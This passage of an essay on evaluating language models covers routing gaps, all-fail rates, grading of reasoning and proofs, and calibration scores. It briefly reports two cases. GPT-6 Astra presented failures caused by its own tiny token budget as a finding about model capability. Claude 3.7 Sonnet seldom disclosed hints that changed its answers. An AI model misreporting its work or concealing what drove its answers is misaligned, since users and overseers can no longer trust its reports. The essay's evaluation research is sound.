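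Each task type also came from a single source. All the programming questions came from LiveCodeBench, so a model that does well on them may be good at programming, or it may only suit that format. The rule also counts a question against Claude Opus 5 even if it failed in only one run, as it did for 11 of its 49 recorded failures, so some of the 29 may be questions that it often solves.

Results on new questions are less encouraging. The routers that Lu and colleagues tested had thousands of questions from which to learn where each model does best, but the best routers still scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. Within single domains, such as mathematics or reading comprehension, the gap was 6.5 to 15.6 points. Giving eight of the routers more than ten times as much training data, a larger program for reading the questions and fuller training raised their accuracy by only 1.24 points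 on average. The two studies used different pools of models, so both may be right about their own. Still, on new questions, task type will probably account for less of the gap than the 21 out of 29 that Lee found.

As mentioned earlier, rarely solved questions account for more than half of the gap that Lu and colleagues measured. In four of their benchmarks, with 9 to 13 models each, they called a question hard if at most three models solved it. In the fifth, with 112 models, the limit was 33. These questions made up only 8.5% to 43% of each benchmark. (Lee quotes different figures from the same study, with the hardest 11% to 35% of questions carrying 70% to 91% of the gap, but they don't match its current version.)

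On these hard questions, the routers kept choosing the models with the best overall records, while the correct answers came from models across the pool. Crossed results would produce this pattern, and so would lucky guesses. However, the test with ten answers per model, described earlier, suggests that luck explains little of the gap on at least one of these benchmarks.

### Questions that every model fails

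Overlap between models also determines the all-fail rate, the share of questions that every model in the pool answers incorrectly. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, shows why this rate matters to anyone who hopes to combine models. (This is not the Teng-Ruei Chen whose work on oracles appeared earlier.) A router or a majority vote can only return an answer that some model gave, so its accuracy can't exceed 100% minus the all-fail rate. The oracle's lead over the best single model is therefore

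best model's error rate − all-fail rate

In a perfectly nested pool the two rates are equal and the lead is zero. Chen measured both rates on three tests.

| Test | Models | Questions | Best model fails | Every model fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 330 | 16.4% | 5.2% (17 questions) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 17.5% | 7.9% (5 questions) |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 15.4% | 0% |

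On MATH-500, about two-thirds of the questions that the best model failed were solved by at least one of the 66 other models. With that many models, a few of those successes may not happen again. The counts are also small, and the 95% interval for the share of questions that every model failed runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Researchers often judge how well models complement each other by the correlation between each pair's failures. Josef Chen proves that these correlations can't determine the all-fail rate for three or more models. His proof uses two sets of results for three models, each of which can be written as a table of four questions.

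| Model | Pool 1: Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Pool 2: Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both pools, every model solves two of the four questions and every pair of models fails together on exactly one, so the pairwise correlations are all zero. But each question in Pool 1 has at least one solver, while all three models in Pool 2 fail Q1, so the all-fail rates are 0% and 25%. Pool 1 also has three questions that only one model solves, while Pool 2 has none. A tester has to use the response table to count how many questions have no solver, one solver or two.

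Chen fitted a standard statistical model to the correlations between all pairs of the 67 language models, and it predicted an all-fail rate of 2.3% on MATH-500, less than half the actual 5.2%. The error grows as more language models are added. Suppose every model fails the same 5% of questions and each independently fails 20% of the rest. Two models then both fail 8.8% of the questions, and five all fail 5.03%. Adding more models can never bring the rate below 5%, but a prediction based on pairwise correlations would keep falling towards zero.

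Questions that every model gets wrong may be too hard for the whole pool, or the answer key or grader may be faulty. Chen's grader for MATH-500 compared answers by rule, and Yang and Hou's regrading, described earlier, found that such a grader had rejected many correct answers to similar problems. Chen had also replaced an earlier extractor that misstated Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy by 26 points. Someone should therefore read the 17 questions before treating 5.2% as a limit on what the models can do. The programming result is more trustworthy in this respect, because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. The MATH-500 pool also left out models built for long reasoning, which might solve some of the 17.

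The 0% all-fail rate on GPQA Diamond is simpler to explain, because when 52 models guess among four options, at least one will almost always be right. To test the effect of the format, Chen removed the options and had 18 models answer the same questions in their own words, with five language models judging the answers by majority vote. All 18 models failed the same 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, which raised the all-fail rate from 0% to 12.7%. Even 18 models guessing blindly would all miss a four-option question only 0.6% of the time, so the smaller number of models can't explain the increase.

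The size of the increase is less certain, because the all-fail rate was 3.8% when one judge's approval was enough and 24.1% when all the judges had to agree. Removing the options can also leave a question without a single clear answer, for example if it asks which of several listed compounds reacts fastest. But the rate was higher than in the multiple-choice version under every judging rule. So if only a few models solve a multiple-choice question, it may be one that none of them could answer without the options. Asking it again in free-response form is an easy way to check.

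### Models that make the same mistakes

Similar models often fail in the same way, which affects how much we can infer from the number of models that solve a question. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. Josef Chen found that models from the same developer's family were also more likely to fail on the same questions, though the effect was smaller. On a mix of four benchmarks, the average correlation between failures was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. On MMLU-Pro, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

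When three models solve a question, it is therefore weaker evidence that most models can solve it if the three come from one family than if they come from different developers. The same goes for failures. If 15 of 20 models are from one family and all 15 fail a question, its low solve rate may mainly reflect that family's weakness.

The finding about accurate models is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues suggest that models are converging in their errors as they improve. They also note that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although better models may be more likely to choose the ones that are closer to correct. Errors in the answer key would also add to the apparent convergence, because two accurate models that both gave the true answer would count as making the same mistake. Checking the key on questions where strong models agree would show how much of the convergence is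 real.

### Predicting success on new questions

A claimed strength is worth more if it predicts results that nobody has seen yet. A fair test has four steps:

1. Define the kind of question by a rule that another person could use to write more of them. The rule can't refer to which models solved the original questions.
2. Collect new questions of this kind from at least two sources, check their keys, and vary the correct answers so that a model gains nothing by always choosing "Yes" or "A". Add equally hard questions of other kinds for comparison.
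3. Before running any model, write down two predictions, one based on general ability alone and one that includes the claimed strength.
4. Run all the models under the same conditions and see which prediction fits better.

Suppose models A and B do equally well on hard questions overall, but someone claims that A is better at contract law and predicts that it will solve 70% of the new contract questions that exactly one of the models solves. If only general ability matters, A should solve about half of them. If the new test has 50 such questions and A solves 35, that result is about 61 times as likely under the claimed strength as under equal ability. If A solves only 27, the result is about 14 times as likely under equal ability, and the claim has failed a reasonable test.

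When A is stronger overall, its general ability should be expected to give it a lead in contract law too. If A beats B by ten points on the comparison questions, a ten-point lead in contract law is not a sign of a particular strength. A 25-point lead would be, provided that the comparison questions are about as hard as the contract law questions and there are enough of both to rule out chance.

The prediction should cover a whole set of questions, because predicting individual results is still very difficult. One of the best routing methods that Lu and colleagues tested finds the training questions most similar to a new question and picks the model that did best on them. It picked a successful model on only 33% to 48% of the hard questions, though no router could succeed on the ones that every model failed. In an experiment by Josef Chen, GPT-5-mini received each question with a summary of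 every model's strengths and chose which model should answer. It chose the best overall model every time.

Lee's table of the best model for each task type would suit this kind of test well, since each entry is already a definite prediction. New programming problems from a source other than LiveCodeBench would show whether the models listed for programming are better at programming or only at that benchmark.

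## Grading the work behind a correct or incorrect answer

New questions show whether a success carries over, but they are slow to write and check. Testers can learn more from the answers they already have by reading how each model reached them. Several correct steps in a row are hard to produce by luck, so if the argument is valid, a lone success is unlikely to be a lucky guess. The model may still have memorised the argument, because it can repeat a published solution as easily as a published answer.

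### Sound and unsound reasoning

Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5, and the options are A (50), B (60) and C (70). There are 50 multiples of 2 and 20 multiples of 5. Their sum, 70, counts the ten multiples of 10 twice, so the answer is 60.

| Answer | Reasoning | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 50 + 20 counts the ten multiples of 10 twice. 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, so B. |
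| Right | Unsound | 50 + 20 = 70. Subtract 2 × 5 = 10 to get 60, so B. |
| Wrong | Sound | 50 + 20 counts the ten multiples of 10 twice. 50 + 20 − 10 = 60, so C. |
| Wrong | Unsound | 50 + 20 = 70, so C. |

Binary correctness gives a 1 to both solutions that end in B, although one of them subtracts 10 for a bad reason. If the range went up to 200, that method would give 130 instead of 120. Binary correctness also gives a 0 to the model that worked out 60 and then picked the wrong letter.

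On a rarely solved question, a mismatch between the answer and the work behind it can change the conclusion. The only model recorded as solving it may have used a rule that fails on the next question. A model that scored 0 may have had the right result until its last line, which makes the 0 poor evidence that it can't solve the problem.

### Equal scores with different reasoning

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, showed six models 4,618 definitions from an international standard and asked whether each was correct. All of them were. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on accepted 33.2%, and the smaller GPT-5 Nano without reasoning accepted 32.9%. For each model, the researchers read the explanations behind 50 acceptances and 50 rejections. Scaling those samples up to all the definitions gives this comparison:

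| Verdict and explanation | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict, sound explanation | 33.2% | 27.6% |
| Right verdict, unsound explanation | 0% | 5.3% |
| Wrong verdict, sound explanation | 41.4% | 1.3% |
| Wrong verdict, unsound explanation | 25.4% | 65.8% |

The two models scored almost the same on verdicts, but about 75% of GPT-5.2's explanations were sound, compared with 29% of Nano's. The samples are small, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap on rejections, where GPT-5.2 gave 31 sound explanations out of 50 and Nano gave one out of 50.

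How much credit GPT-5.2 deserves for those rejections is debatable. It often criticised the definition accurately but held it to a stricter standard than the official one. The prompt also has a slot for the definition but not for the term it defines. If the models never saw the term, their scepticism was sometimes reasonable.

Ejaz and colleagues also falsified the definitions by deleting a phrase or swapping key words. GPT-5.2 rejected 96.1% of these with reasoning on and 96.2% with it off. With reasoning on, all 50 sampled explanations of correct rejections were sound, compared with 44 of 50 with it off. If an answer counts only when both the verdict and the explanation are right, GPT-5.2 scores about 96% with reasoning and 85% without.

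Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake. It accepted 37% of the falsified definitions, and in 62% of the sampled cases its explanation had engaged with the fault. For example, one definition of demand paging, a way of managing computer memory, omitted the words "to main storage". Opus supplied the missing detail by describing pages moving into main memory, then accepted the definition.

Grading the reasoning can also measure ability more consistently than grading the answers. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people check every reasoning step of five models from 2024. In one question format, the model had to say whether a proposed answer was true or false.

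| Model and questions | Right choice when "True" is correct | Sound reasoning when "True" is correct | Right choice when "False" is correct | Sound reasoning when "False" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, mathematics | 98.3% | 57.0% | 10.0% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 7B, deduction | 99.3% | 30.7% | 19.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5, deduction | 16.3% | 48.7% | 92.7% | 53.7% |

Gemma tended to answer "True" and GPT-3.5 "False". Changing which answer was correct moved their scores by 76 to 88 points, but moved the share of sound reasoning by only 5 to 28 points.

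### How often correct answers have flawed reasoning

Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, analysed 10,734 reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that models write before an answer. The traces came from Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on school mathematics, science questions and questions that combine several facts. On average, between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers had flawed reasoning, a much-quoted figure. The share for a single model on one type of question ranged from 44.3% for Mistral on mathematics to 83.8% for Qwen on the multi-fact questions.

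In one of Advani's examples, a model works out 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and writes down 12. The multiplier should be 0.15, and 80 × 0.2 is 16, but the two errors cancel and the answer is correct.

Advani called a trace flawed if its average step score was below 0.8. Judge models gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. Whether a single error makes a trace flawed therefore depends on how many steps it has.

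| Solution | Score | Flawed at 0.7? | Flawed at 0.8? | Flawed at 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps, one wrong | 0.67 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four steps, one wrong | 0.75 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Five steps, one wrong | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |
| Three steps, one partly flawed | 0.83 | No | No | Yes |
| Ten steps, two wrong | 0.80 | No | No | Yes |

Advani tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between missed flaws and false alarms, but gives the rates only for 0.8. The rates could change a lot within this range, because short solutions with one error score there. A threshold of 0.8 can also be too lenient, because it passes a solution with two wrong steps out of ten, even though those two errors can ruin the argument.

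The paper's account of the scoring is inconsistent too. The main text describes three judges, a three-level step score and models run without randomness. The appendix lists different judges, a yes-or-no prompt and settings with randomness. Under that prompt, a judge checks whether the supplied context fully supports each step, so a true statement drawn from general knowledge could fail. The study is decent evidence that these small models often reached right answers through faulty reasoning. I would not apply the "50 to 69%" figure to other models, especially current leading ones.

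An error in a model's reasoning trace doesn't always undermine its answer, because the model can notice the mistake and fix it. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label 15,282 responses from 15 small open models. On MATH-500, when GPT-4o found at least one failure in the reasoning, models trained to reason at length still reached the right answer 40.8% of the time, compared with 17.8% for ordinary versions. Some of these right answers are real recoveries, but others are lucky guesses, which the paper counts as a type of failure. A score that averages over all steps can't separate the two, so graders should judge the argument the model settles on.

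### Grading whole proofs

Competitions such as AIME require only a number, while mathematical olympiads require a full proof. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) graded 11 leading models on proofs for that year's US olympiad and found that they fell well short of the rigour required, despite strong results on final-answer contests. *MathArena* (2025) uses a program to check final answers and has two experts mark each proof independently.

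Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, compared final-answer accuracy with proof correctness on the same problems. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or finalists in their countries' selection, marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. For 112 problems with a known final answer, they graded only solutions that had reached it. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%, so a ranking by final answers overrated o3.

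Those models are more than a year old, and current ones write far better proofs. The method still applies to any pair of models with similar scores. For example, the base models' lead on AIME disappeared when Wen and colleagues required acceptable reasoning as well as a correct answer.

### Code that passes its tests

In programming, tests serve as the answer key, but code can pass them and still be wrong or unusable. In 2025, Wang, Pradel and Liu studied this problem in SWE-bench Verified, which runs only some of each project's tests. About 8% of the patches it counted as correct failed the developers' full set of tests. Roughly 30% of the patches that passed behaved differently from the human fix, though many of those differences were harmless or hard to judge.

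Reviewers may also reject code that passes its tests. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR found none of it ready to merge without changes. Typical problems were missing tests, inadequate documentation and poor code quality.

Newer benchmarks are meant to include such standards in the score. FrontierCode grades code against production standards, and Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on its hardest part, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, a summary by the software vendor Vellum. A tester comparing two models on a few hard programming tasks can ask a maintainer to review every patch that passed, without saying which model wrote it.

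### Epoch AI's hand-graded comparison

Much office work has no automatic test, so Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. It grades the results against a rubric, a list of requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, so all-or-nothing scoring would have given them all zero. On the rubric, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

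The size of the gap is uncertain. The previous round, in October, had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round was about as large, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, the standard error would be about 9 points and the gap would be just under two standard errors.

Hand grading doesn't always separate models that tie on benchmarks. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) reported 65% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models' index scores were also close, at 166 and 164. But Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra set a record in mathematics while Fable led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, so the models differed by subject despite their similar index scores.

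A rubric score of 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. Hong and colleagues point out that models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that a human would have had to revise or reject every one of these outputs. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models with a token budget so small that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' capabilities. Someone reading only the conclusion could easily have missed the mistake.

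Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable either, because Epoch AI drops tasks that models have mastered. It removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try.

People can also grade finished work all or nothing. The Remote Labor Index counts how often a model's work on a freelance project is at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. This score is easier to interpret than a rubric average because each success is work a client could accept, but it can't show how close the failures were to passing.

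### Partial credit and apparent jumps

Partial credit depends on who writes the scale. Olympiad graders usually award 0 to 7 points. Substantial progress earns 4 points on the scale in *RefGrader* (2025), but only 1 in a grading prompt from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), and only if it appears in the marking guidelines. The same incomplete proof could score 57% on the first scale and 14% on the second.

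All-or-nothing scoring avoids that choice but exaggerates differences on long problems. If a solution needs ten steps and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability, the chance of a fully correct solution is that probability raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
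| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |

This can make one model the only solver of a question even when it is only modestly better than the others. Suppose model A gets each step right with probability 0.95, and each of five rivals does so with probability 0.8. A will be the only solver on 34% of such questions. A is more reliable at each step, but its rivals can do every step that it can.

Right-or-wrong scoring can make steady progress look sudden. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that this explained many reports of abilities appearing abruptly as models grew. When they measured how far GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems were from the correct ones, instead of marking each answer right or wrong, they found smooth improvement rather than jumps.

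Jason Wei, who had led earlier work on these abilities, replied that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that credit for a near miss like 37 is arbitrary. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it is compatible with the claim that the underlying improvement was gradual. A more serious challenge comes from Du and colleagues, who found in 2024 that models stayed at chance level on some tasks, even under smooth scoring, until their error in predicting training text fell below a threshold. So the scoring rule explains some sudden gains, but probably not all.

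The ten-step calculation also assumes that models never fix their mistakes. If a model with a 0.8 chance of getting each step right learns to catch and correct half of its errors, its effective chance rises to 0.9 and its score rises from 11% to 35%. The gain comes from a new skill, which grading the first draft of each step would not measure.

Current models still show large gaps between partial and full credit. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30% of Sales Tasks* (2026) describes a company's own benchmark of 49 models on 36 tasks. Most leading models had average scores of 85% to 91%, but the leaders fully completed only about 30% of the tasks. Ten of the 49 models fully completed none. A high average score is compatible with a low completion rate. If each task had nine or ten independent requirements and a model met each with probability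 0.88, it would fully complete about 30% of the tasks.

### Errors and bias in grading

Expert graders sometimes disagree even on whether a proof is correct. In the Open Proof Corpus, two judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs both had marked. If they err independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked.

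If a judge misgrades 5% of valid proofs and 5% of invalid ones, its errors matter much more on hard problems, where few proofs are valid. When half of all proofs are valid, 95% of those the judge accepts will be valid. When only 5% are valid, the judge will accept valid proofs making up 4.75% of the total and invalid proofs making up another 4.75%, so half of the apparent successes will be false. Requiring two independent judges to accept a proof raises the valid share back to 95%, but also rejects about a tenth of the valid proofs. A second judge helps less if both tend to overlook the same errors.

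Grading models are cheaper than human graders, and GPT-5 matched the human verdicts on 90.8% of the proofs. But their errors can run mostly in one direction. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grading model without reference material overscored weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points out of 7. Another grader gave near-zero marks to proofs that began with a failed approach and then succeeded. Most attempts at rarely solved problems are weak, so generous marks would make the tested models look closer to success than they are. *RefGrader* got much better results by giving the grader several reference solutions.

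Style can sway a grading model too, as with the judge mentioned earlier that seemed to reward confident medical prose. Models rarely report that they can't solve a problem, so a failed proof may read as confidently as a valid one. In Epoch AI's test, the models also preferred their own output to better human work. A tester can check for style bias by having the grader mark plain and polished versions of the same argument.

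Knowing the correct answer can also influence a grader. GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the traces for Nyandwi and colleagues. One label recorded whether a model's tone matched the strength of its reasoning, which shouldn't depend directly on whether its answer was right. On text questions, the answer was right in 99.6% of the traces with this label and 20.0% of those without it. Some gap is expected because good reasoning leads to right answers, but one this wide suggests that knowing the correct answer influenced the labels. Relabelling a sample without the correct answer would show how much.

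RAND lists the expense and slowness of expert grading as a main obstacle to evaluating models at scale. The Open Proof Corpus, for example, took its 13 judges four weeks. Rarely solved questions are more manageable because they have few correct answers to read. The 410 such questions in LLMRouterBench have at most 1,230 correct answers in total, about as many responses as Ejaz and colleagues read.

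Even a perfect grader sees only the written reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Song and colleagues saw models pick "True" or "False" first and write their reasoning afterwards. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned it only 25% of the time. Many providers also hide the full reasoning or show only a summary.

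Written reasoning therefore supports some conclusions better than others. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. But a plausible explanation of a medical diagnosis doesn't show that the model will use the same considerations for the next patient, and a flawed explanation doesn't prove that the model reached a correct answer by luck.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can grade a model's proof if the model writes it in the formal language of a proof assistant such as Lean. A small program then checks that every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results. If any step is invalid, the whole proof fails, however confidently the model explains it.

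A 1 in the response table then means that the model produced a valid proof of exactly the stated theorem, not just a right answer with unsound reasoning. Lucky guesses also aren't a concern when the model gets many attempts, because a proof that passes on the thousandth attempt is as valid as one that passes on the first.

For the counting problem at the start of this section, Lean would not accept "subtract 10 because 2 × 5 = 10" as a reason, but it would accept a proof that checks all 100 numbers one by one. That proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the model understands why the overlap matters. To test the method, a tester has to state a more general theorem, such as one about any range of numbers.

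People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If it accidentally assumes that a number is both above 5 and below 3, any conclusion follows and the proof is worthless. They also have to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, since Lean lets authors declare new axioms.

Software and people divided the work of checking the AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong nuclear force. Lean, a proof-checking program, checked the logic, and people had to judge whether the formal statement captured the physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reported in November that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

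A score of 0 is less informative, because a model may be able to prove a result in ordinary language but not formally. In 2025, according to Dekoninck and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many problems from a university-level competition in ordinary language as the best formal prover solved in Lean. Formal proving has improved greatly since then, but a tester should still ask for a proof in ordinary language before concluding that a model can't solve the problem.

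Testers can also have a computer check parts of a proof. *ProofGap* (2026) takes single steps from written solutions and asks models to prove them in Lean. Its balanced set pairs 280 steps with the 280 complete theorems they come from, and each model gets eight attempts at each step and theorem. This gives a form of partial credit that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. A model that proves the steps but not the theorems can carry out the details of a plan it is given, but may not be able to come up with one.

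## Measuring confidence as well as correctness

Someone who asks a model a hard question at work usually has neither a grader nor an answer key to check the answer. The model's own stated confidence is the easiest indication to get of which answers to trust, and a tester can collect it by adding one line to the prompt.

Suppose three models answer the same 20 hard questions and state how likely each answer is to be correct. Each gets five right, so right-or-wrong scoring can't distinguish them.

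| Model | Confidence on its 5 right answers | Confidence on its 15 wrong answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% model | 90% | 90% | 0.61 |
| 25% model | 25% | 25% | 0.1875 |
| 60/20 model | 60% | 20% | 0.07 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. Lower scores are better. The 60/20 model had 60% confidence in its 5 right answers and 20% in its 15 wrong ones, so its score is (5 × 0.4² + 15 × 0.2²) / 20, or 0.07.

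### Calibration and separation

The 25% model is perfectly calibrated because it assigns 25% confidence to every answer and 25% of its answers are correct. But because its confidence is always the same, it doesn't help a user choose between answers. The 60/20 model is less well calibrated, since all of its 60% answers are correct and all of its 20% answers are wrong. Yet a user who relied only on its 60% answers would get five correct answers and no wrong ones.

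This second quality is separation, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of it, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The 60/20 model scores 1 and the other two score 0.5, which is what random confidence would give.

The Brier score combines both qualities. If a tester groups a model's answers by stated confidence, it equals

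*s*(1 − *s*) + calibration penalty − separation credit

where *s* is the share of all answers that are right. The calibration penalty is the average squared gap between a group's confidence and its share of right answers. The separation credit is the average squared gap between a group's share of right answers and *s*. Larger groups count for more in both averages. Here *s*(1 − *s*) is 0.1875 for all three models.

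| Model | Calibration penalty | Separation credit | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% model | 0.4225 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 25% model | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 60/20 model | 0.07 | 0.1875 | 0.07 |

Poor calibration is easier to fix than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. Replacing every 90% with 25% would lower the 90% model's score to 0.1875, but its right and wrong answers would still have the same stated confidence. The replacement values should be based on results from other questions, because small samples can mislead. Five answers that each have a 60% chance of being right will all be right 7.8% of the time, so the 60/20 model's perfect record at 60% doesn't show that it should have stated 100%.

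### Scoring rules that reward honest confidence

Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model states *q*. Its expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A model therefore gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

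Many reasonable-looking scoring rules don't reward honest confidence. If a tester used the plain gap between confidence and result instead of its square, a model with a 25% chance of being right would have an expected score of 0.25 + 0.5*q*, where *q* is its stated confidence and lower scores are better. The model would average 0.375 by honestly stating 25%, and 0.25, the best possible average, by stating 0% every time.

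The term *p*(1 − *p*) makes Brier scores hard to compare between question sets. A model that gets one of 20 questions right and always states 0% confidence scores 0.05. This is better than the 60/20 model's 0.07, even though the first model's confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

### Binned calibration error

The most common measure of calibration alone is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, then finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

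The 90% model has an error of 0.65 and the 25% model has an error of 0. The 60/20 model's error depends on the bins. With ten equal bins, its right and wrong answers fall in separate bins and the error is 0.25. With a single bin, the error is only 0.05, the difference between its average confidence of 30% and its accuracy of 25%, because underconfidence on the right answers offsets most of the overconfidence on the wrong ones.

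A model can also have a low calibration error when its answers are useless. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the extreme example of a model that always states 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero if all its answers are wrong and 100% if they are all right.

### Why hard questions are a difficult place to measure calibration

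Separation is harder to distinguish from luck on hard sets because they contain few right answers. If confidence were random, the chance that the five right answers out of 20 would get the five highest confidences would be one in 15,504, so the 60/20 model's separation is unlikely to be luck. But if only one of 20 answers were right, it would get the highest confidence by luck one time in 20.

Small bins exaggerate calibration error. If two answers each have a 50% chance of being right, both will be right a quarter of the time and both will be wrong a quarter of the time. A bin holding only those two has an expected gap of 0.25 between confidence and accuracy, even though the model's confidence is exactly correct. The 25% model's perfect result is also partly luck. With a true success rate of 25%, it would get exactly five of 20 right in only about one run in five.

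Choosing questions because a model failed them causes a larger problem, which adding more questions won't solve. If a tester keeps only those questions, the model's recorded accuracy on them is 0%, so any confidence above zero looks too high. Running the model again on the same questions removes the part of this effect that comes from luck, as it does for accuracy.

Nearly every model will look overconfident on a hard set defined by other models' failures, even in a fresh run. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. On 200 of the questions, most other models fail, and this model gets 60 right. It gets 640 of the other 800 right. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but it looks 40 points overconfident on the hard questions and 10 points underconfident on the rest, because it couldn't have used the other models' results when it stated its confidence.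 Wrong answer keys also collect in such sets and add to the effect.

Calibration is safer to measure on the whole benchmark, or on a part chosen by something known before the models answer, such as the subject. A tester can also select answers by the model's stated confidence and check how often the model is right when it states at least 90% confidence, which is what a user needs to know.

### ConfidenceBench

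In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private four-option questions. A quarter of the questions describe physical scenes, such as a marble in a mug that someone turns upside down. Another quarter require precise arithmetic, and a quarter ask for a particular word in a well-known text. The rest are meant to have unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times. One human volunteer answered them once, with internet access and a minute per question.

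The table shows some of the results. The fourth column gives the Brier score each model would have had if it had always stated its own average accuracy as its confidence.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from stating average accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
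| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, and give first place to Claude Opus 4.6. Their main evidence for this is weak, because the two Brier scores are equal to three decimal places and vary by 0.006 to 0.012 between runs. The comparison with average accuracy supports the conclusion better. Opus's confidence improved its score by 0.079 over a constant statement, and Gemini's by 0.040. Gemini reached the same Brier score largely by getting more questions right. Its calibration error was also higher than that of five other models, though this measure varies between runs too.

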